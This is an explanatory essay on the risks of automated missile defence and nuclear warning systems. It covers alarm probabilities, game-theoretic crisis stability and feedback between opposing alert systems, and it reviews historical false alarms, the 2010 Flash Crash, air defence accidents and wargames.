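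Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 in 100,000 intervals without an attack. In peacetime, the chance of an attack in one interval might be 1 in 10 million. Over ten billion such intervals, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would therefore be caused by a real attack.

In a crisis, the chance of an attack in any given interval might be 1 in 10,000. Ten billion intervals would then contain a million attacks. The system would detect 990,000 of them and raise the same 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack.

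| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | If the threshold is 75% | If the threshold is 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | Hold | Hold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | Hold | Fire |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | Fire | Fire |

The sensors and the rule are the same in every row. Software that fires whenever the calculated chance of an attack exceeds its threshold would not fire at false alarms during years of peace, but would fire at the first one in a crisis. A good peacetime record is therefore weak evidence that such a rule is safe.

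The calculation depends on the estimate of 1 in 10,000, which would have to come from someone's judgement of the crisis, since there is no record of surprise attacks between nuclear powers to check it against. If neither government intends to attack, every alarm is false, including one that the software rates as 91 per cent likely to be real. If an interval lasts ten minutes, this system gives a false alarm about once every two years. In a 13-day crisis, each side would have about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the chance of one on at least one side would be nearly 4 per cent.

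A cruder rule is to fire at any alarm, as in the Office of Technology Assessment's example, where a fourth missile triggers the launch of interceptors. The owner of such a system would probably switch it on only when relations were bad. Whoever put it on alert would then be estimating how likely an attack was, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled the risk that American or Russian leaders would launch missiles after a false alarm. They took one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate and assumed each crisis would last 13 to 30 days. On those assumptions the two countries would spend less than 0.2 per cent of the time in a crisis, but crises accounted for about half of the average risk. The estimated yearly chance of such a launch was very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range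 of 0.02 to 7 per cent.

The concentration of risk in crises comes partly from Barrett and colleagues' assumption that leaders would want both satellites and radar to report an attack in calm times, but would accept either one in a crisis. If relying on one type of sensor raised the false alarm rate in the example above to 1 in 1,000, an alarm in a crisis would mean only a 9 per cent chance of attack. Software that recalculated this chance would not fire, but software that fired at any alarm would fire by mistake a hundred times as often as before.

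### Why a first-strike advantage may not be enough

The threshold shows how much fear would justify an attack, but not how two governments that both prefer peace would come to fear each other that much. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell studied games in which there is an advantage to striking first, and found four general conditions that guarantee nobody does. He concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to this advantage, which is only one of several factors that determine whether a crisis is stable.

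In *Stability and the lack of control*, Powell (2009) describes a large class of games with significant first-strike advantages in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero. With M nuclear powers, where M is more than two, a crisis is completely stable if the threshold for striking first is above (M − 1)/M, which is 67 per cent for three powers and 75 per cent for four. If Powell's threshold is the one derived above, a crisis among three powers would be stable with losses of 60, 80 and 100, but the result would not guarantee stability with losses of 20, 60 and 100.

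A rational state in a crisis can back down instead of attacking or waiting. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes a crisis as a series of choices between quitting and holding on at greater risk. Suppose a government would lose 100 if it waited and was attacked, 60 if both sides attacked, 20 if only it attacked, and nothing if neither did. If it thinks an attack is as likely as not, its expected loss is 50 from waiting and 40 from attacking. If giving up the disputed territory would mean a loss of only 10 and end the danger, backing down is by far the best choice. An opponent who understands this has less reason to expect an attack, and so less reason to launch one.

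This is a good argument against the idea that two frightened governments must eventually attack each other. But it holds only if one side has time to concede and the other notices the concession and believes it. Those conditions are much easier to meet over several days of diplomacy than in the three minutes an interceptor might take to reach its target.

A missile defence can also make a government less willing to back down. Powell expects that the United States would press its interests harder in a crisis if it had one. Unless the defence was extremely effective, this would increase the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, even if American leaders judged its performance correctly. The alarm calculation would then start from a higher probability of attack, before any sensor report.

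Instability may also have a benefit. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, finds that conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. States have good reason to avoid small wars that could turn into very large ones. Two states with dangerous automated battle managers might therefore have fewer crises, though each crisis would be riskier. But a state will be cautious for this reason only if it knows how dangerous the other's system is, which is hard to know when the system's rules are hidden.

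### When the two sides see things slightly differently

Later models show that peace can be fragile even between rational governments with very good information. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) compares two versions of a game in which two groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack.

In one version, both sides know exactly what peace is worth, and each knows that the other knows. Peace can last as long as neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, which in the terms used above means that *a* is positive. How much a side would lose in a surprise attack makes no difference, because neither side expects one in a peaceful equilibrium.

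In the other version, each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. A group that is close to attacking cannot tell whether its opponent's estimate is a little higher or lower than its own, so it has to treat an attack as about as likely as not. Peace can then last only if the threshold is above 50 per cent, that is, if a > c − b, even when the errors are extremely small. Costs of 60, 80 and 100 meet this condition, but costs of 20, 60 and 100 do not. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that in the second case, immediate conflict is the only outcome possible under this uncertainty.

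When a, b and c differ between the two sides, peace survives if the product of their values of a is greater than the product of their values of c − b. If a, b and c are 60, 80 and 100 for one side and 20, 60 and 100 for the other, the products are 1,200 and 800, and peace survives. Two sides that both had the second set of values would go to war. Making one side less vulnerable can therefore protect both. Schelling had made a similar point about two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault, arguing that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

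A real government probably would not follow this reasoning through every layer of what each side thinks the other thinks. The model is more useful as a warning that two governments can each know the other prefers peace and still be unable to rely on that preference.

*Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) applies the model to a country that acquires a missile defence when its rival has none. The defence makes a surprise attack less damaging, so its owner has less reason to strike first out of fear. But, as with the partial defences discussed earlier, protection from retaliation makes an unprovoked attack more tempting. Without uncertainty, this temptation always outweighs the reduction in fear, and peace becomes harder to sustain. With uncertainty, either effect could be larger, but the defence is likely to be destabilising if governments care enough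 about the future, because it reduces the fear of surprise only in the first round of a war, while the protection from retaliation lasts for all later rounds.

That model leaves out attacks on the defence itself. *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems* (O'Neill, 1987) includes them in a simple model of a nuclear exchange. It finds that space-based defences tend to harm stability unless they are very large and the side that strikes first has no relative advantage in attacking the other's defence. The orbital duel calculation implies that the first striker would have no such advantage if each platform carried one interceptor, but would have one if each carried ten.

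According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), fear of being attacked makes a state more aggressive when conflict would bring small losses and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects aggression becomes more cautious. Both governments might expect small losses from a battle between unmanned satellites, but not from a nuclear exchange. Fear could therefore lead them to fight in orbit while still deterring them from attacking each other's territory.

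### When the player is a fixed rule

All these models assume a player who decides during the crisis whether to attack. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." With an automated rule, the owner has made the decision in advance. Schelling also remarked that fast warning is useless if the person in charge is "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as quickly as a computer. Giving the decision to software removes that delay, even when waiting would be wise.

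A fixed rule is easier to study and predict than a person. If each side could confirm that the other's battle manager would never fire at a satellite that had not fired, much of their fear of being struck first would be unfounded. But Schelling pointed out that inspecting a warning system does not reveal how much evidence its owner will demand before acting. If a rival did learn the rule, it could work out how far to go without triggering a response. A third country could also imitate the signs of an attack and start a war between the other two. Schelling credited the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns with exploring this danger.

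A person who receives an alarm can still call the other side and offer a concession, and this option makes backing down the best choice for a frightened government. A battle manager that follows a fixed rule cannot reconsider the rule or offer a concession when the alarm comes. It can only fire or hold, unless its designers have given it other choices, such as moving its satellites out of range.

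The rule may also commit the state that adopts it to a war, which affects the rival's calculation in two opposing ways. If one state's battle manager fires at every alarm, a rival that attacks it will almost certainly face return fire. With losses of 20, 60 and 100, the rival would then lose 60 where it might have lost 20. This raises its threshold for attacking from 33 to 60 per cent, so the rule does help to deter a deliberate attack.

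But the same rule makes even an entirely peaceful state dangerous. If its sensors give one false alarm in 100,000 intervals, it will attack by mistake at a hundred times the peacetime risk assumed earlier. If its rival has equally good sensors, an alarm on the rival's side now means a 50 per cent chance of attack, which is still below the new threshold. If the first state's sensors gave false alarms twice as often, the chance would be 66 per cent, and the rival would do better to fire. Each state therefore benefits when the other has good sensors, and Schelling suggested that the richer side might prefer to pay to improve its opponent's warning system.

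## What does removing human delay do to two systems that react to each other?

When both sides run their defences by fixed rules, each side's sensors detect the other's actions and its system responds to them. A false alarm can lead one side to make real preparations, which the other side's sensors will correctly identify as a threat. People used to slow this exchange down, and sometimes stopped it. Without them, it can run as fast as the hardware allows.

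### Two opposing forces as one system

Coupling is the degree to which one system reacts to what another does. Bracken applied the idea to the Cold War in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*. An army can lose one unit and fight on, so its units need not all react to every threat. But a single submarine near the coast might destroy much of the other side's bomber fleet, so commanders of nuclear forces tie their weapons closely to their warning sensors and plan their reactions in advance. Since each side's sensors also monitor the other side's forces, Bracken thought that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become "a single gigantic nuclear system".

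Bracken's precedent was the summer of 1914, when European governments mobilised their armies in response to each other's mobilisations. Nothing malfunctioned, but each mobilisation moved Europe a step closer to war, and there was no way to reverse the process.

*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) also argues that two alert systems can set each other off, using a false alert on 3 June 1980 as an example. One faulty chip led the crews of about 100 American B-52 bombers to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off from Hawaii. The Soviet Union might have seen this and raised its own alert, which American sensors would then have detected. Borning thought that in calm times the combined system had enough hysteresis, or resistance to small disturbances, to absorb an error or two. In a crisis, officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning as a computer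 error, and the two systems would become more tightly coupled. As far as the public knew, nobody had ever tested both command systems on high alert at the same time.

There is little evidence of how strong the coupling was. Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness after the June 1980 alert, though they would not promise the same result next time. In April 1978, two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the American coast. According to Bracken, the United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this response, and the submarines soon withdrew. The American reaction seems to have calmed the situation, so coupling does not always lead to escalation.

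In *Computer War*, the Soviet control theorist Boris Raushenbakh described how conflict could escalate between two automated defences that both worked perfectly. He imagined an orbiting system, A, that counts signs of danger. One sign makes it track more closely, and two to four raise its readiness in steps. At five it takes non-nuclear action, such as destroying some of the other side's satellites, and at six it starts a nuclear war. If the signs disappear, it steps back down.

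System B follows the same kind of rule, and each system is stable by itself. But each counts the other's preparations as a sign of danger. If an unusual event in space gives A one sign, A begins preparing. B detects this and begins preparing too, which gives A a second sign. A then prepares further, and the process can continue until war starts.

Neither designer can test for this, because each side keeps its software secret and the two systems first run together when both are on duty. Raushenbakh objected to the remedy of ignoring minor signs and responding only to a clear attack, because the designers would have to choose the threshold years in advance. If a real attack is expected to produce five signs and the sensors report three or four, a system that requires all five might miss a disguised attack, while one that accepts fewer might start a war by mistake.

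Raushenbakh's sequence reaches war only because every step by one side gives the other a new sign. If A had to take two steps before B noticed anything, the sequence would stop after A reacted to the first false sign. How strongly each side reacts therefore matters as much as whether it reacts.

Bereanu (1983), in *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System*, argued that two opposing arsenals in an arms race become a single stockpile that can set itself off at random. The model combines errors in warning software, which Bereanu considered unavoidable, with the time weapons take to reach their targets. Shortening that time, by making weapons faster or stationing them closer, can drastically raise the probability of self-activation, which reaches 1 under certain conditions.

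Any result of this kind depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, it adds up to 63 per cent over a century and eventually approaches certainty. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. The risk could fall even if software errors are unavoidable, because engineers may fix errors faster than new ones appear, or put better safeguards around them. Even a constant risk could take a very long time to matter. Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk of a launch after a false alarm at 0.02 to 7 per cent a year, which would add up to anything from 2 to 99.9 per cent over a century. Bereanu's point about delivery times is more useful, because shorter flights leave less time to find an error whatever the long-term trend.

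### A simple model of two alert levels

Let x and y be the two sides' alert levels, measured as the amount above normal. Each level relaxes towards normal over a time T, and rises with the other side's level times a gain, g. This loop gain measures how strongly one side's reaction answers the other's. The rates of change are:

dx/dt = (gy − x)/T

dy/dt = (gx − y)/T

Adding the two equations shows that the combined level, x + y, changes at a rate of (g − 1)(x + y)/T. It dies away if g is less than one and grows exponentially if g is greater than one, doubling every 0.693T/(g − 1), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The two levels also converge, whichever side had the false alarm.

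Suppose g is 1.2, so each side reacts somewhat more strongly than the other's behaviour warrants. The relaxation time might be 300 seconds if people make the decisions and half a second if software does.

| | T = 300 seconds | T = 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the alert to double | 1,040 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Time from 1% of full alert to full alert | 1 hour 55 minutes | 11.5 seconds |

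In this model, speed removes the time to correct the instability but does not create it, since T has no effect on whether the alert grows. Officers on the slower system would have nearly two hours to work out what was happening or telephone the other side. If g were 0.8, the alert would halve in the time it takes to double in the table, so a fast system would also recover from a false alarm much sooner than a slow one.

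If the two sides have different gains, the alert grows when the product of the gains is greater than one. If one side has a gain of 1.8 and the other has a gain of 0.5, the product is 0.9 and the alert dies away. One side can therefore stabilise the pair by reacting less, though this might increase its risk of being caught unprepared.

The ratchets of 1914 correspond to a system that never relaxes, in which any positive gain, however small, makes the alert grow. Software that promptly lowers its alert level when the warning signs disappear would be safer in this respect than the armies of 1914.

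The model leaves out a great deal. Nobody has measured g for a real pair of forces, and it is probably not constant. If Borning was right, g is below one in calm times but rises with the alert level, so a small disturbance would fade while a large one would keep growing. A relaxation time of half a second also assumes that each side can see the other's reactions almost at once. An opponent cannot see a change in a computer's internal alert level, only its effects, such as a satellite changing orbit or a radar switching on, and some of those take minutes. A runaway alert becomes an attack only if somebody has written a rule that makes the weapons fire at a certain alert level.

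### Time, disbelief and independent information

People damp this loop because they take time to respond, disbelieve some of what they see, and can look for information from outside the system. Designers who remove people lose all three effects unless they recreate those effects some other way.

Delay is useful because errors take time to find. If an error takes two minutes to discover on average, with the same chance of discovery in every second, fewer than 1 per cent of errors would remain undiscovered after ten minutes, but 37 per cent would after two minutes. With the 15 seconds available against a solid-fuelled missile in its boost phase, 88 per cent would still be undiscovered when the interceptors launched. A programmed pause can provide time without a person, but it achieves little unless something checks the alarm during the pause.

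A system reacts less strongly to a signal when the people operating it can disbelieve the signal. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that automatically ordered about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. If software had been carrying out the orders, all of them would probably have gone on alert.

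But disbelief can also make people ignore a real attack. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, expressed concern that repeated false alarms might have this effect. According to Podvig, Soviet operators were sceptical partly because they knew their warning equipment was unreliable. Improving the equipment would reduce false alarms, but operators might then be more inclined to believe those that remained.

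Independent information can remove the false alarm altogether. The United States looked for confirmation of an attack from both infrared satellites and radars, which detect a missile later in its flight. In *Overlapping False Alarms*, the mathematician Linn Sennott calculated how often this check would fail by coincidence. If each kind of sensor produced 100 false alarms a year and each took 3.5 minutes to resolve, a radar false alarm would arrive during an unresolved satellite false alarm about once every 15 years.

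The rate of such coincidences is proportional to the time it takes to resolve an alarm. Software that correctly dismissed each false alarm in two seconds would make them about 100 times rarer, which is a good argument for automating the checks. But Sennott assumed that the alarms were unrelated, and a fault in a computer that handles both kinds of data could produce two apparently independent warnings at once.

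### When human correction makes things worse

Control theory also offers an argument against relying on people, because late corrections can destabilise a system. Suppose an officer lowers a force's alert level each second by 1 per cent of the excess over normal shown in the latest report. If the reports are 100 seconds old, the alert level overshoots a little and then settles. If they are 200 seconds old, the officer keeps lowering it long after it has returned to normal, then has to raise it again, and the swings get bigger each time. The swings start to grow when the delay exceeds about 157 seconds (π/2 divided by the correction rate of 0.01 per second). The other side could interpret each upward swing as a new alert.

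A supervisor also has to act quickly enough. In the alert model with g above one, corrections proportional to a delayed report cannot stabilise the two sides unless the delay is shorter than T/(g − 1), even if both sides apply them. That limit is 1,500 seconds for the slower system in the table and 2.5 seconds for the faster one. People could stabilise the slower system with gradual adjustments, but not the faster one. They could still break the loop by ordering the software to stop reacting, provided the order arrived before either side launched weapons.

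The June 1980 alert shows how a correction can arrive late. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated it for the Senate and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that the duty officer at the Pentagon had called a high-level conference to end the incident. Under standing procedures, the conference led the Pacific command aircraft to prepare for take-off. The aircraft left the ground after the warning centre had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A step meant to calm the situation therefore produced a new military movement that the Soviet Union could have seen.

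People under pressure can also make each side react more strongly to the other. The psychologist Marianne Frankenhaeuser wrote in *To Err is Human* that stress narrows attention, leads people to interpret ambiguous messages as what they expect to see, and makes them slower to revise their conclusions. She thought a sudden change from monotonous monitoring to an emergency could briefly paralyse an operator's thinking. An operator who has only a minute to stop an automated system might spend much of it unable to think clearly.

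On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Bracken writes that General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that these events might trigger NATO's plan for all-out nuclear strikes. The jets turned out to be swans, and the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president's aircraft. The bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Each report had made the others seem more credible. Software that combines data from many sensors could make the same mistake if it were designed to treat simultaneous events as related.

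### What stopped the false alarms

The best-known false alarms give some idea of which human contributions mattered most. They can be compared with the Office of Technology Assessment's four-missile rule, under which computers launch interceptors when they count a fourth missile in a rapid series. A stricter version would also require confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

On 5 October 1960, the warning system at the North American air defence command (NORAD) indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to Borning. A new radar at Thule, in Greenland, had detected the rising moon. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, although Bracken writes that NORAD believed it for a time. An automated system following the four-missile rule would probably have fired. One following the stricter rule would have held fire, but that rule needed infrared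 satellites, which did not enter service until about a decade later. No part of the warning system had broken. Its designers had not thought about the moon, so even a mathematical proof that the software met its specification would not have exposed the problem.

On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow fed its data into the live warning system, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

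White House aide William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other sensors had detected nothing. That same autumn, according to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom had argued against launching missiles quickly on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

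Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected no attack. Officers had also been sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. A system using the four-missile rule would have fired. One using the stricter rule would have held fire if it took its data directly from the sensors, but might also have fired if it relied on the central computer, because a realistic simulation could include matching reports from both kinds of sensor.

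Five days after this episode, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message calling the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger". He may have known of it only from the newspapers. A diplomatic complaint after five days does couple the two sides, but very slowly and weakly.

On 3 June 1980, a failing chip replaced zeros with twos in routine messages. This made a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, falsely show two missiles launched from submarines. The number rose eighteen seconds later and soon reached 200. At one point the Pentagon's display falsely showed that 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed.

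According to Hart and Goldwater, officers disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Borning writes that the alert was over after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but according to Brown's memorandum the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. The shorter figure may cover only the most serious stage. A system following the four-missile rule would have fired within seconds, but one whose rule used sensor data directly would have held fire.

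On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then several more. The computer classified this as a missile attack and automatically passed the warning up the chain of command. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite centre, had the equipment checked, and the crew found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture showed no missiles. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later found the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

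The four-missile rule might well have fired, depending on how close together the reported launches were. The stricter rule would not have fired unless the radars also gave a false alarm. Podvig argues that popular accounts exaggerate the danger, because senior commanders would probably have recognised the mistake without Petrov. Even if they had missed it, they would probably have done no more than send a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. Soviet procedure was then to wait for evidence of nuclear explosions.

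On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large scientific rocket climbing from Norway towards the North Pole, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had probably not reached the radar's operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to speak to military leaders. Podvig doubts this, and cites evidence that officers demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin only after the incident. It is therefore unclear how far the alarm went or who dismissed it.

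A defence following the four-missile rule would have held fire because there was only one rocket, but one designed to stop a single missile might have fired. The information in Norway's announcement would have helped, but a second kind of sensor would not have, because the rocket was real and a satellite with a good view would have confirmed the launch.

| False alarm | Main reason for disbelief | Four-missile rule | With a second kind of sensor |
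|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Not clear | Probably fires | Holds |
| Test data, 1979 | Radars saw nothing | Fires | Holds if it reads the sensors directly |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Sensors saw nothing, displays disagreed | Fires | Holds if it reads the sensors directly |
| Petrov, 1983 | No visual confirmation, too few missiles | May fire | Holds |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Not clear | Holds | Holds |

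These judgements concern systems that nobody built, but the 1980 incidents also tested a real rule. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, even if the data were ambiguous. On 3 June, an error led the crews to start their engines. Engineers changed the software to catch the error if it recurred, but the change failed on 6 June and the crews started their engines again. The rule did little harm because the crews could switch the engines off. Afterwards, the command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data under most conditions before acting.

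Officials disagreed about how close these incidents came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to starting a nuclear war, and credited the people in the system with preventing any irrevocable reaction. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views are compatible with the evidence, because the bombers did react, but an attack would still have required several more decisions.

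The incidents probably make human judgement look better than it is. All five occurred when there was no immediate military confrontation, when scepticism is easier, although relations were very tense in 1983. They are also few, and in each, people either got the answer right or had time to recover. People were not the only safeguard, either. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives much of the credit to conservative engineering that kept software out of critical functions.

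Checking the sensors was decisive in exposing the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and software could do that faster than a person. This should make an automated defence safer against faults in its own computers, but such checks help less in the boost phase. Borning puts radar detection of a Soviet intercontinental missile at up to 15 minutes after launch, long after its engines have stopped. A boost-phase defence would have to rely mainly on satellites, which produced the false alarm in 1983. Several satellites could check one another, but not reliably if they all used the same faulty software.

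Podvig thinks the most important Soviet safeguard was the decision not to rely on launching before enemy warheads landed. Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack, so commanders could doubt a warning and wait. The owner of an orbiting defence that an enemy could largely destroy in three minutes would not have that option.

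## What have accidents, wargames and experiments shown?

There is no public record of two automated missile defences fighting each other, so all the evidence is indirect and comes from accidents, wargames and experiments. A close comparison would involve two opposing sides whose software reacts to each other's actions, decisions made too fast for people to check, and real weapons. Each kind of evidence has only some of these features.

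| Evidence | Do the sides react to each other? | Does software decide? | Did it really happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market crash of May 2010 | Yes | Yes, in fractions of a second | Yes, but without weapons |
| Air defence accidents | Rarely | Partly, with people supervising | Yes |
| Wargames | Yes, though sometimes against a script | No, people choose the moves | No |
| Language models playing leaders | In some studies | Yes, but slowly | No |
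| Surveys about automated threats | No | Only in the scenario | No |

### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American markets, published a joint reconstruction that September.

According to the regulators, investors were already nervous about European debt when an investment firm set out at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The firm left the selling to a program that aimed to sell a volume equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.

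High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, other buyers came in and the price began to recover.

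The selling program's rule had a loop gain, as do the alert levels of two opposing forces. Suppose each contract it sells leads to n trades within the next minute, counting the sale itself and every resale. The program then sells 0.09n more contracts in the following minute, so the loop gain is 0.09n. By this route alone, sales would grow without limit only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times a minute. But with n at 5, the gain is 0.45 and the program would end up selling about 1.8 times as fast as without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.45)). A loop with a gain below one can therefore still make a disturbance much larger.

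Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini transaction, reported in 2017 that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Like Raushenbakh's two imaginary defences, the traders' programs could take part in a runaway process without malfunctioning.

In 2015, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied the market data and concluded that the spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash. Specialists with detailed records still disagreed about the cause years later, so two governments would probably struggle to establish within minutes who had started an exchange of fire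 in orbit.

The crash is good evidence that programs with different owners can amplify a disturbance before people understand it. These programs had traded with each other every day, whereas two opposing battle managers might interact for the first time in a crisis.

The crash is much weaker evidence that such a process would end in disaster, because markets have sources of stability that a battle lacks. A falling price eventually attracts buyers, but a satellite's destruction gives its owner no similar reason to stop fighting. The exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, and no neutral body could pause two rival defences. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) cite the crash as a warning about automated nuclear launch, and note that the market recovered, whereas nobody could fully repair the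 damage from even one nuclear weapon.

### Patriot and Vincennes

In air defence accidents, people or software operating real weapons decide under time pressure whether a track is a threat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot crew fired at a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that, because of the way the aircraft was flying, the Patriot software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired in self-defence. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

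On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* that a false ballistic missile track appeared and an officer ordered the crew to make its launchers ready, meaning only to prepare. But the battery was in an automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone ordering it to.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board also explained that rare errors mattered because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot deployments, which gave the batteries millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Having so many opportunities for rare errors also makes most peacetime warnings of attack false.

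In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, fired an anti-radiation missile and hit a friendly Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. The pilot's fear of being attacked is a small example of what could drive preemption between battle managers, but a person decided to fire and the exchange ended after one shot.

The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* made an error that the ship's software had not made. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but the US Navy's investigation found that crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship and wrongly identified it as an F-14 fighter. The captain gave permission to fire, and the ship launched its missiles about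 seven minutes after the airliner had taken off. The investigators thought that stress had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

A rule that relied only on the recorded track might have spared the airliner, and more time or more distrust of the software might have saved the Tornado. These accidents are therefore poor evidence that either people or software would generally be safer. They do show that having a person in charge is not enough if that person has a minute to decide and no independent information. No second automated system fired back in any of them, so they do not show a spiral.

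The Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggressiveness. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN only advised people, but a battle manager that compared the chance of an attack with a threshold would need a similar estimate, and its data could be biased in the same way.

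### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia. In the game, China, the United States and its allies had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published an account of the moves in a wargame. In the game, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to operate fully autonomously during a joint exercise near disputed islands. China only watched at first, then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port on the advice of its AI system. The American players could not see the point of the blockade.

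When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet. The ships' defences responded, but the fleet suffered damage and casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

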